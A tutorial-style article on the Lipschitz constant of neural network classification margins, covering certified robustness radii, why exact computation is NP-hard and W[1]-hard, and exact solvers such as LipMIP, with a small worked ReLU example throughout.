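# The Lipschitz constant of a neural network's classification margin: why it is costly to compute, how it is bounded, and how restricted networks avoid the computation

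## What is the Lipschitz constant of a margin, and what does it guarantee?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), who used a condition of this kind to establish when a differential equation has exactly one solution. A neural network that classifies images computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is that score's lead over the next highest. Dividing the margin by its Lipschitz constant gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the prediction, because the constant limits how fast the margin can shrink as the image changes. The exact constant is infeasible to compute for an ordinary deep network, so researchers either bound it from above or design networks whose constant is known from the start.

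Interest in such guarantees goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that a change too slight for a person to notice could make a well-trained deep network misclassify an image. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) add in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, that Biggio and colleagues had independently fooled support vector machines and neural networks at test time. Random noise rarely causes misclassification unless it is large, but an attacker who searches for a harmful perturbation can find one with little computation.

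Recent models still have this weakness. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list accuracies for four classifiers that had adversarial training, which means training on deliberately perturbed images. The best, a Swin-L transformer, labelled 79.7% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs correctly, but 62.3% when an attack could shift each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. Models that describe pictures in words are also vulnerable. With changes of that size, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, got a current open vision-language model to name an object of their choosing and deny the one really there in 38% of image pairs. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, since a better one may succeed, and Brau and colleagues recount that many defences held only until someone devised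 a better attack.

### Logits, margins and constants

A classifier with K classes computes K raw scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x) from an input x. The raw score of a class is its logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction; call it c. For each rival class j, the pairwise margin is

m_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x),

a function of the input in which c stays fixed while x moves. The margin is the smallest of the pairwise margins, in other words the lead over the strongest rival. The prediction remains c as long as every pairwise margin is positive. When one of them reaches zero there is a tie, and a tie counts here as the end of the lead.

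The running example is a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden units that output max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁) and max(0, x₂). A unit of the form max(0, z) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and a network whose hidden units all have this form is a ReLU network. The first logit is the sum of the first two hidden units, which equals |x₁|. The second logit is the third hidden unit, max(0, x₂), and the third logit is always 0. At the input (3, 1) the logits are 3, 1 and 0, so class 1 wins, with a pairwise margin of 2 over class 2 and 3 over class 3. The margin is the smaller of these, 2. Class 2 wins wherever x₂ > |x₁|. Class 3 never wins, but it ties with the other two where x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≤ 0.

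The Lipschitz constant of a function g with a single output, also called the global constant, is the largest value of |g(x) − g(y)| / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of different inputs. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest value of the same ratio over pairs inside a stated region, such as a ball around one image.

Both depend on how distance is measured. The p-norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. Setting p = 2 gives ordinary Euclidean distance, and letting p go to infinity gives the max norm, which records only the largest change to any one coordinate. The 4/255 above is a max-norm figure. The choice of norm makes a great difference in high dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and shifting every one of them by 4/255 moves the image about 6.1 in Euclidean distance, so a radius is meaningful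 only if its norm is given. Distances from here on are Euclidean unless another norm is stated. For a linear map, which multiplies its input by a matrix W, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of W, called its spectral norm.

The Lipschitz constant of a single-output function can also be found from its gradient, without comparing pairs of inputs. It equals the largest dual norm of the gradient over all inputs. The dual norm of a vector z is the largest inner product of z with any vector of length at most 1, so it measures how much a linear function with gradient z can increase over a step of unit length. If the p-norm measures distance between inputs, the dual norm is the q-norm, where q is the conjugate of p, meaning 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the max norm is the sum of absolute values.

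The Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in the function to distance between inputs, equals the largest dual norm of the gradient. The change from x to y is the integral of the function's slope along the straight line between them, and no slope exceeds the largest dual norm, so the ratio cannot exceed it either. A short enough step from the steepest point, in the steepest direction, gives a ratio as close to that norm as one likes. Because the argument requires the straight line to stay inside the domain, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a systematic review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), states the equality for convex domains.

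ReLU networks have kinks, where no gradient exists. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extended the result to them by replacing the gradient at a kink with the set of all weighted averages of the gradients nearby. Because a norm is convex, its largest value over this set occurs at one of the gradients being averaged. *LipBaB* (2021), a paper on exact computation, therefore concludes that the kinks need no separate treatment. Software can still return the wrong gradient at a kink. For example, Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere, as 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and note that PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at zero.

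A ReLU network is affine on each linear region, which is a set of inputs for which the same hidden units are active. In principle, one can therefore find the Lipschitz constant of a pairwise margin by computing its gradient in each region and taking the largest gradient length. Large networks have too many regions to list, and computing the constant exactly is NP-hard. The example network has four regions, the quadrants of the plane. The pairwise margin over class 2, |x₁| − max(0, x₂), has gradient (±1, −1) in the upper two quadrants, with length √2, and (±1, 0) in the lower two, with length 1. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore √2. The pairwise margin over class 3 is |x₁|, with constant 1.

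### From a constant to a radius

Suppose the prediction at x is c, and let L_j be the Lipschitz constant of the pairwise margin m_j. Add a perturbation δ to the input. By the definition of the constant, m_j changes by at most L_j‖δ‖, so

m_j(x + δ) ≥ m_j(x) − L_j‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than m_j(x) / L_j, and class j cannot catch up within that distance. For the prediction to hold, no rival may catch up, so the smallest of these distances decides:

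radius = min over rivals j of m_j(x) / L_j.

A certified radius is a distance within which the prediction provably does not change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula from Lipschitz continuity alone and illustrates it with a graph of a pairwise margin against the input. The graph must lie inside a double cone with its tip at the current point and sides of slope ±L_j, so the margin cannot reach zero before the lower side of the cone does.

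In the example network at (3, 1), a tie with class 2 requires moving at least 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, and a tie with class 3 at least 3/1 = 3, so the certified radius is 1.41. This equals the true distance to the boundary, because the nearest tie is at (2, 2), one step left and one step up. Under the max norm, the constant for class 2 is |1| + |−1| = 2 and the radius is 1, which is also exact because moving to (2, 2) changes each coordinate by 1. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that the formula is always exact for linear classifiers. For nonlinear classifiers, the certified radius can be smaller than the true distance but never larger.

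Treating the pairwise margin as one function can give a larger guaranteed radius than adding the Lipschitz constants of the two logits. In the example, these constants are 1 for |x₁| and 1 for max(0, x₂), so the sum is 2 and the radius at (3, 1) drops to 1. The sum is exact only if a single step can lower one logit and raise the other, each at its maximum rate. Here the logits depend on different coordinates, so a step of length 1 cannot change both by 1.

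Replacing L_j with a number that is too large only shrinks the radius, but a number that is too small invalidates it. Certifying a radius therefore requires an upper bound, which someone has proved to be at least the true constant. An estimate is not enough because it may fall below the true constant. Suppose someone samples gradients of the example's first pairwise margin, happens to draw only points with negative x₂, and concludes that the constant is 1. The formula then returns a radius of 2 at (3, 1), but class 2 wins at (1.9, 2.1), which is only about 1.56 away.

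### One constant for all the rivals

Many methods do not produce a separate L_j for each rival. They produce one constant L for the whole vector of logits F(x) = (f₁(x), …, f_K(x)), such that ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that this is enough for a certificate:

radius = margin / (√2 L).

The factor √2 arises because the margin is a difference of two logits. Let e_c be the vector with a 1 in place c and zeros elsewhere. The pairwise margin m_j is then the inner product of e_c − e_j with F. When the input moves by δ, the logit vector moves by at most L‖δ‖, so the inner product changes by at most L‖δ‖ times the length of e_c − e_j. That length is √2, because the vector has one entry of 1, one of −1, and zeros elsewhere. A logit change of length L‖δ‖ reduces the margin most when it lowers the logit of class c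 and raises that of class j by L‖δ‖/√2 each, for a total reduction of √2 L‖δ‖.

The same argument works for any p-norm, provided the same norm measures both inputs and logits. The factor multiplying L is then the q-norm of e_c − e_j, which is 2^(1/q), where q is conjugate to p. This factor is √2 for Euclidean distance, 2 for the max norm, and 1 for the sum of absolute values. Luo and colleagues prove the result in this form. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) write the radius in the equivalent form 2^(1/p)/2 times margin over L.

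Each logit of the example network follows its own coordinate with a slope of at most 1, so the logit vector has L = 1. The one-constant radius at (3, 1) is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, which matches the radius from the separate pairwise constants, but the two don't match in general. Adding 10x₁ to all three logits leaves every pairwise margin and prediction unchanged, because the added term cancels in the subtraction. The separate constants therefore stay at √2 and 1, but the logit vector's constant rises to about 17.9 and the one-constant radius at (3, 1) falls to 0.08. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a variant that recovers part of such losses by using differences between the rows of the last layer's weights.

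### How much gets lost between the bound and the boundary

A global constant has to cover the steepest place in the whole input space, however far that place is from the image in question. Hein and Andriushchenko explain why this hurts good classifiers in particular. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large areas, with sharp transitions between classes, and the transitions alone would set its global constant. Their own certificate, the first to come with a formal guarantee for each individual input, therefore uses the local constant on a ball of radius R around x:

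radius = min { min over rivals j of m_j(x) / L_j(R), R }.

The guarantee is capped at R because the local constant bounds how fast the margin changes only inside the ball. The formula holds for every R, so we can choose the R that gives the largest guarantee. A larger R raises the cap but can also raise the local constant, because the larger ball may include points where the margin changes faster.

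Two more inputs to the example network show both effects. At (3, −4) the logits are 3, 0 and 0, and the global constants give a radius of 3/√2 ≈ 2.12. Inside a ball of radius 3 the second coordinate stays negative, so the second logit stays at 0 and both pairwise margins have a local constant of 1. The certified radius rises to 3, which is exact. At (3, −1) the logits are the same, and a ball of radius 1 again gives local constants of 1. Without the cap, the formula would certify a radius of 3, which is too large because the tie at (1, 1) is only 2.83 away. With the cap, the certified radius is 1, which is worse than the 2.12 from the global constants. No choice of R improves on 2.12 for this input.

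On real networks, a local Lipschitz bound usually gives a stronger guarantee than a global one. For networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko obtained local bounds up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a reason to expect a gap in deep networks too. Its global bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the gradients near a particular input may be far smaller.

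All this fits into one chain. For a given input, and a local region large enough for its cap not to matter,

margin / upper bound ≤ margin / global constant ≤ margin / local constant ≤ true distance to the boundary,

where each constant is that of the margin itself. Tsuzuku and colleagues tried in 2018 to measure the three gaps on a network without any special training. Their upper bound was a product of layer constants, a type that goes by the name of norm-product bound. The estimated ratios were 39.9 for the first gap, 1.13 for the second and 1.82 for the third, which multiply to about 82. So the radius they could certify was roughly one eighty-second of the smallest perturbation that their attack found. The split between the gaps is less secure than the total, because they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they came across, and those can be too small. Still, a factor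 of 40 in the first gap against 2 in the other two together suggests that on this network the trouble was the bounding method far more than the idea of dividing by a Lipschitz constant. Eight years on, Brau and colleagues still describe the product of layer constants as typically far too pessimistic for networks that nobody has designed or trained with the constant in mind.

A loose bound is therefore weak evidence about whether a network is robust. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds for the layers of an ImageNet network and found them large. They warned that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, whereas small bounds would rule them out.

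A large margin is also weak evidence of robustness. Multiplying every logit of the example network by 10 raises the margin at (3, 1) to 20, but it also raises the Lipschitz constant tenfold, so the radius is still 1.41. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of two networks around one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. In a ResNet-56, an ordinary convolutional network with 56 layers, the margin at the picture was 10.2 and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the margin's local Lipschitz constant must be at least about 146. The other network consisted of 1-Lipschitz layers, which can never enlarge the distance between two inputs, so its L is at most 1. Its certified radius was about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.34 by the √2 formula. That margin is a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but the guaranteed distance is more than three times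 the one at which the ResNet failed. The comparison covers only one plane through one picture, but it is enough to show that a large margin does not guarantee robustness.

### Certified, verified, correct

Brau and colleagues distinguish two kinds of program that can establish that a prediction is stable. A verifier takes a classifier, an input and a distance ε, and either proves that no perturbation up to ε changes the prediction or returns "unknown". A complete verifier produces a counterexample whenever one exists. A certifier takes only the classifier and the input, and computes a radius within which the prediction is stable. A complete verifier could also be used to find a radius by repeated halving of ε, but each step would require a hard search. With a known Lipschitz constant, finding a radius takes only one evaluation of the network and one division.

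In the example network, a complete verifier run at (3, 1) with ε = 1.5 would return a point such as (1.95, 2.05), where the network predicts class 2. With ε = 1.2, it would confirm that the prediction is stable. A program that relied on the crude sum of logit constants would return "unknown" for ε = 1.2, because that sum certifies only a radius of 1.

Robustness and certifiability are also separate properties. An adversarially trained network may be hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, but its certified radii will be tiny if its margins are small.

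A certificate guarantees that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the neighbourhood of x, even if that prediction is wrong. Researchers therefore compare methods by certified robust accuracy at a stated distance ε, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Four test inputs to the example network illustrate the calculation.

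| Input | True class | Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, 4) | 2 | 2 | 2.12 |
| (2, 1.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.12 |

Ordinary accuracy is three out of four, because (3, 0) is misclassified. At ε = 1 the certified robust accuracy is two out of four. The point (3, 0) still counts as an error despite its large radius, and (2, 1.5) is classified correctly but lies too close to the boundary to be certified.

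The measure is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy, because a loose Lipschitz constant may make the certified radius of a safe input too small. Accuracy under attack, such as the 62.3% for Swin-L, is an upper bound, because the attack may have missed perturbations that would change the network's prediction. For a standard network with only a norm-product bound, the gap between the two can be nearly as large as the accuracy itself.

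## Why can no efficient algorithm compute the constant exactly?

Loose bounds would matter little if we could compute the true constant. Checking every linear region of a ReLU network always finds it, but large networks have too many regions to check. Theorems from 2018 to 2026 show that no method can do much better on every network unless widely held conjectures about computation are false.

### The constant as a maximum over regions

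Papers count layers in different ways. Here, a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden layers of ReLU units, followed by an affine output layer without ReLUs, so the example network has two layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) count the same way in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, and most of the strongest theorems below are theirs.

On a linear region C, a pairwise margin is an affine function a_C · x + b_C, whose gradient is the fixed vector a_C. The Lipschitz constant, which equals the largest dual norm of the gradient, is therefore a maximum over finitely many vectors:

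L = max over regions C of ‖a_C‖,

where ‖·‖ is the dual norm.

The margin's gradient on a region depends only on which hidden units are active there. In a two-layer network, hidden unit k computes max(0, w_k · x + b_k), and the margin multiplies this output by a weight v_k. If the unit is active, it adds v_k w_k to the gradient, and otherwise it adds nothing. The example network has w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1, 0) and w₃ = (0, 1). The output weights are 1, 1 and −1 for the margin over class 2, and 1, 1 and 0 for the margin over class 3.

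| Region | Active units | Gradient, margin over class 2 | Length | Gradient, margin over class 3 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | 1 and 3 | (1, −1) | √2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | 2 and 3 | (−1, −1) | √2 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | 2 | (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The largest lengths are √2 and 1, as before. Three units have eight possible on-off patterns, but only four occur here, because exactly one of the first two units is active wherever x₁ is not zero.

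For larger networks, Froese and colleagues describe a layer-by-layer enumeration. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on at a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most about n^d regions. Within each region, the inputs to the second hidden layer are affine, so its n units divide the region with n more hyperplanes, again into at most about n^d regions. After ℓ − 1 hidden layers, the number of regions is at most of the order n^((ℓ−1)d), and the running time is that number times a polynomial in the size of the network.

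With two inputs, the number of regions is manageable. A single hidden layer of 1,000 units divides the plane into at most 500,501 regions. With ten inputs, the maximum is already about 2.7 × 10²³. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. For an input of this size, the formula n^d overestimates the number of regions, because 1,000 units have only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰¹. But all of these patterns occur if the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, which is possible because there are far more coordinates than units.

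The large number of regions shows that checking them one by one is slow, but it doesn't prove that the problem is hard. A linear program can have exponentially many corners, yet polynomial-time algorithms find the best one. Proving that no efficient algorithm exists takes a different kind of argument.

### What "hard" means here

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture called P ≠ NP. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) · N^c, where N is the size of the input, f is any function, and the exponent c does not depend on d. Enumerating regions is not such an algorithm, because its exponent grows with d. The usual evidence that a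 problem is not fixed-parameter tractable is a proof that it is W[1]-hard, just as the usual evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm is a proof that it is NP-hard. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, is the conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables and three-part clauses can be true takes time exponential in n.

All the proofs below are reductions. Each starts with a problem already known to be hard, such as finding a pattern in a graph, and constructs a network whose Lipschitz constant determines the answer. A fast algorithm for the constant would then also solve the original problem.

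### From exact values to approximations

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Euclidean constant is NP-hard for two-layer ReLU networks. In essence, their network has one output, which adds up its hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, w₁ · x) + … + max(0, w_n · x).

The gradient on a region is the sum of the w_k whose units are active. When the w_k are linearly independent, any subset of units can be active together, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that is a sum of some of the w_k. Write σ_k = 1 if w_k is in the sum and 0 if not. The squared length is σᵀHσ, where H is the matrix of inner products between the w_k. Maximising such a convex quadratic function over the corners of a cube is known to be NP-hard.

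A search that lengthens the sum one step at a time can miss the maximum even with only three vectors. Take (5, 0), (−3, 3) and (−3, −3). The search starts with the longest vector, (5, 0), and stops there with a length of 5, because adding either or both of the others makes the sum shorter. The maximum length is 6, from (−3, 3) + (−3, −3) = (−6, 0). The corresponding network has that gradient at the input (−1, 0), where only the second and third units are active.

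This theorem concerns exact computation, but a certificate does not need the exact constant. An upper bound that is at most 10% too large would shrink every radius by at most a tenth. Jordan and Dimakis therefore asked whether the constant is easier to approximate, for the max norm and for the sum of absolute values. Their network has two hidden layers (three layers as counted here) and encodes the problem of finding a largest independent set, which is a largest set of a graph's vertices in which no two are joined by an edge.

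The network has one input per vertex. The first hidden layer clamps each input to the range from −1 to 1. The second has one unit per vertex, which is active only if the vertex's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1. Two neighbours therefore can't both have active units, so the active units mark an independent set. The output weights make each active unit add at most 1 to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and at some input vector each active unit adds exactly 1. That sum is the dual norm for max-norm distance, so the constant equals the size of the largest independent set. For the other norm, Jordan and Dimakis add one input that feeds every unit in the second layer, so that the slope along this input gives the number of active units.

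The largest independent set in a graph is hard to approximate, so the network's Lipschitz constant is too. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of s^(1−c) for any c > 0, where s is the size of the network's description. Setting c = 1/2 shows that even a factor of √s cannot be guaranteed.

### Few inputs do not help

The network in Scaman and Virmaux's proof needs at least as many inputs as hidden units, and the one in Jordan and Dimakis's proof needs an input for every vertex, so neither theorem rules out an efficient algorithm for networks with few inputs. Such an algorithm would be useful because control systems often have only a handful of inputs, and researchers often assume that images lie near a surface of much lower dimension than their pixel count.

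Froese and colleagues ruled out this possibility for general ReLU networks by proving that computing the constant of a two-layer network is W[1]-hard in the input dimension, whichever p-norm measures distance. Their proof starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours. The task is to decide whether the graph contains a clique with one node of each colour, meaning that every two of these k nodes share an edge. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm for this task has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k.

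The network has one input x_c for each colour c. Every node has a whole-number label, chosen so that no two pairs of labels have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. The network adds up two kinds of small building blocks, called gadgets.

- A node gadget looks at one input x_c. It is zero except for a spike of height 1 at the label of each node of colour c. The spike rises with slope 8 over a distance of 1/8 and falls equally fast.
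- An edge gadget looks at the sum x_r + x_l for two colours r and l. It has a spike of height 1 at the label sum of each edge between those colours, rising with slope 4 over a distance of 1/4.

Three ReLU units are enough for one spike. There are k node gadgets and k(k − 1)/2 edge gadgets, T in total.

Suppose all T gadgets are positive at the same input. Each x_c then lies within 1/8 of the label of some node of colour c, which gives k nodes, one of each colour. For any two of these nodes, the sum of the two inputs lies within 1/4 of the sum of their labels. Since the edge gadget for these two inputs is positive, the graph must have an edge with that label sum. All the sums differ, so this edge joins the two nodes. The k nodes therefore form a clique. Conversely, if the graph has such a clique, setting each x_c to the label of the clique's node of colour c makes every gadget positive.

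This determines the network's maximum output, but the Lipschitz constant depends on slopes. Froese and colleagues therefore add one more input, y, and replace each x_c by x_c + Ty. A node gadget on the rising side of a spike now has slope 8T in the direction of y. So does an edge gadget, because each of its two inputs grows by T per unit of y, and 4 · 2T = 8T.

If there is a clique, all T gadgets are rising at the point where y is 0 and each x_c is 1/16 below the right label. Their slopes along y add up to T · 8T, so the constant is at least 8T². If there is no clique, at most T − 1 gadgets are active on any region. The gradient of each has length at most 8T + 8, where 8T comes from y and at most 8 from the other inputs, so the constant is at most (T − 1)(8T + 8) = 8T² − 8. An algorithm that could tell these two cases apart would therefore determine whether the clique exists.

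A graph with three nodes, one of each colour, labelled 1, 2 and 4, has T = 6 and is small enough to check by hand. If all three edges are present, the constant is at least 8 · 36 = 288, and in Euclidean distance it is about 289.3. Without the edge between the nodes labelled 2 and 4, the general argument shows that the constant is at most 280, and its actual value is about 241.1.

The network has only k + 1 inputs, which makes this proof stronger than the earlier ones. Searching for a clique of k nodes takes time with an exponent proportional to k, so computing the constant takes time with an exponent proportional to the input dimension d. For any fixed number of layers, enumerating the regions is therefore close to the best possible method. Froese and colleagues do not know whether time n^(cd) with c below 1 is achievable, however, and halving the exponent would reduce 10³⁰ steps to 10¹⁵.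 They also point out that restricting two-layer networks to sparse or small weights does not remove this difficulty, because each hidden unit in their construction has only a constant number of non-zero weights, all of moderate size.

The spikes in this proof need output weights of both signs. A two-layer network whose output weights are all positive is convex, and its constant is easier to compute when distance is measured by the sum of absolute values. For Euclidean distance, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that computing the constant is still W[1]-hard in the input dimension. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, proved the same of the Lₚ constant for every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. They mention that an AI pipeline had independently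 proved the Euclidean case.

For these convex networks, the constant can at least be approximated. Froese and colleagues cite a randomised algorithm that comes within a fraction ε of it in time (1 + 2/ε)^d times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, the first factor is about 1.7 × 10¹³ for an error of 10% and about 10²³ for an error of 1%. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana showed that some steep growth of this kind is unavoidable for deterministic algorithms, because none can run in time g(d) times a polynomial in 1/ε and the input size, for any function g, unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable.

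### Zero or not zero

The clique reduction alone rules out only very accurate approximations, because the values 288 and 280 differ by less than 3%, and this relative gap narrows as T grows. However, adding one more layer to the network makes the relative gap infinite.

A new network sums the gadgets without the extra input y, subtracts T − 1, and passes the result through a final ReLU unit. If the graph has no clique, then at every input at least one gadget is zero, so the sum never exceeds T − 1. The network therefore outputs 0 everywhere, and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If the graph has a clique, the sum reaches T at some input, so the network outputs 1 there and 0 far away, and its Lipschitz constant is positive.

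Now suppose that an algorithm is guaranteed to return a number between L and αL, for some factor α. It must return 0 when L is 0 and a positive number when L is positive, so its answer shows whether the clique exists. No factor can therefore be guaranteed efficiently, even a factor of a million or one that grows with the network. Allowing a fixed additive error instead doesn't help, because multiplying the last weight by a large number multiplies L by the same number, which can make a positive L much larger than the error while 0 stays at 0.

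Earlier work had shown that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks, and Froese and colleagues extended this to W[1]-hardness in the input dimension. The argument depends on the third layer, because a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a two-layer network's function is zero everywhere.

If P ≠ NP, any polynomial-time method that always returns a valid upper bound must return a positive number for some three-layer network whose constant is 0. The bound is still correct, and a certificate based on it is still sound, but no such method can guarantee that its bound is within a given factor of the true constant for every network.

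### One input and many layers

The problem is trivial for a network with a single input and one hidden layer, because n units divide the line into at most n + 1 intervals. With more hidden layers, it is no longer trivial. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) proves a theorem about these deeper single-input networks as a step toward a result in control engineering. The paper's depth D counts only hidden layers, so it corresponds to D + 1 layers here.

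The construction repeatedly folds the interval from 0 to 1. The tent function 2 · min(x, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and two ReLU units can compute it. Composing two copies gives two tents, three copies give four, and n copies give a zigzag with 2^n straight pieces. Twenty copies use 40 hidden units and produce 1,048,576 pieces.

There are also 2^n ways to set n yes-or-no variables, and Li and colleagues match each setting with one interval. They then encode a list of conditions of the form "this or that", where each part is a variable or its negation. On each interval, the network's output is a tent whose height is the number of conditions its setting meets. The tent's slope is its height times 2^(n+1), so the Lipschitz constant is 2^(n+1) times the largest number of conditions any setting meets. For example, every setting of a and b meets exactly three of the four conditions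 "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", so the constant is 3 · 8 = 24.

Finding that largest number is MAX-2SAT, a standard hard problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor smaller than 22/21 (about 1.048), and the same limit applies to the Lipschitz constant of deep networks with one input. Froese and colleagues proved a stronger result by combining depth with the zero-or-not argument. In their network, the early layers convert a single input number into a string of digits, and the later layers test the choices those digits represent. Approximating the constant within any factor is therefore NP-hard for networks of unlimited depth, even with one input.

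### Margins inherit the hardness

All these theorems are about networks with a single output, while a certificate requires the Lipschitz constant of a margin. Margins are no easier in general, because any single-output network g can be turned into a classifier with logits (g, 0, …, 0). The pairwise margin of class 1 over every other class is then g − 0 = g, so its Lipschitz constant is that of g. If g is negative at the input of interest, adding a large enough number to the first logit makes class 1 the predicted class there without changing any slopes. An efficient algorithm for the constants of margins would therefore also compute the constants of all single-output networks efficiently.

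Margins are no harder either, because a pairwise margin is a single-output ReLU network. It has the same hidden layers as the original network, and its output weights are the difference of two rows of the last weight matrix. One pass through the regions is therefore enough for all the rival classes, as in the table for the example network.

Checking directly whether an output can cross some threshold, without computing the constant, is also hard. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a two-layer network ever has a positive output, one of the simplest verification problems, is also W[1]-hard in the input dimension.

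### What the theorems leave open

These hardness results concern the worst case, meaning that every efficient algorithm fails on some networks. The networks in the proofs are artificial, with narrow spikes at carefully chosen whole numbers, and training is not designed to produce them. Exact solvers finish on small trained networks, often much faster than their worst-case running time. But no theorem here shows that the constant is easy to compute for trained networks. Froese and colleagues suggest that one would need very specific assumptions to keep the number of regions small, and they find it unclear which assumptions would be natural or whether networks trained on real data meet them.

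Efficient upper bounds also remain possible if they need not be guaranteed tight for every network. How loose they are on a given trained network has to be measured. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the norm-product bound was loose by a factor of about 40 on one network, but another bound may be much tighter on the same network without contradicting any theorem.

The third option is to restrict the network's weights, because the proofs depend on being free to choose them. For instance, if every layer is 1-Lipschitz, a designer can get a valid bound without searching the regions.

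## What does it cost to compute or bound the constant around a single input?

A small ball around one input contains fewer linear regions than the whole input space, so a search that would never finish for the global constant may finish for a local one. Hein and Andriushchenko's local certificate requires the largest dual norm of each pairwise margin's gradient over the ball. For deep networks, exact solvers take from a fraction of a second to many hours, while quick upper bounds take milliseconds to minutes to compute.

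In the example network, a local constant certifies a larger radius than the global one at (3, −2.9), where the logits are 3, 0 and 0. Throughout a ball of radius 2.9 around this input, x₁ stays positive and x₂ stays negative, so only the first hidden unit is active and both pairwise margins equal x₁. Their local constant is therefore 1. Dividing the margin by this constant gives 3, but the constant is valid only inside the ball, so the certified radius is 2.9. The global constant certifies only 3/√2 ≈ 2.12. The true distance to the decision boundary is 3, because classes 1, 2 and 3 tie at (0, −2.9). A ball any larger than 2.9 includes points with positive x₂, which raises the local constant for class 2 to √2 and reduces the certified radius to 2.12.

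One computation with a ball of radius R = ε is enough to certify a fixed distance ε. Finding the largest possible guarantee takes several computations with different values of R.

### Exact computation with LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis published the first method that provably computes the exact constant of a ReLU network, for inputs measured by the max norm or the sum of absolute values. Their method, LipMIP, writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. For a pairwise margin, it works as follows.

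1. Find a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input z of every hidden unit over the region. If l is positive, the unit is always active, and if u is negative, it never is. Any other unit is undecided and gets a variable a, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not.
2. Write the forward pass as constraints. The inequalities l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua force a to match the sign of z. The unit's output is y = az, a product, but four linear inequalities express it: la ≤ y ≤ ua and z − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ z − l(1 − a). If a = 0, the first pair forces y to be 0. If a = 1, the second pair forces y to equal z.
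3. Write the backward pass in the same way. Backpropagation starts from the margin's output weights and works back towards the input. It multiplies by a at each hidden unit and by a transposed weight matrix between layers. Each multiplication by a is again the product of a 0/1 variable and a bounded number, so the same four inequalities express it.
4. Maximise the dual norm of the resulting gradient. For max-norm distance this is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and an entry whose sign is unknown needs one more 0/1 variable.

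The forward and backward passes share the variables a. Without the forward pass, the solver could choose any combination of active units, even one that no input in the region produces.
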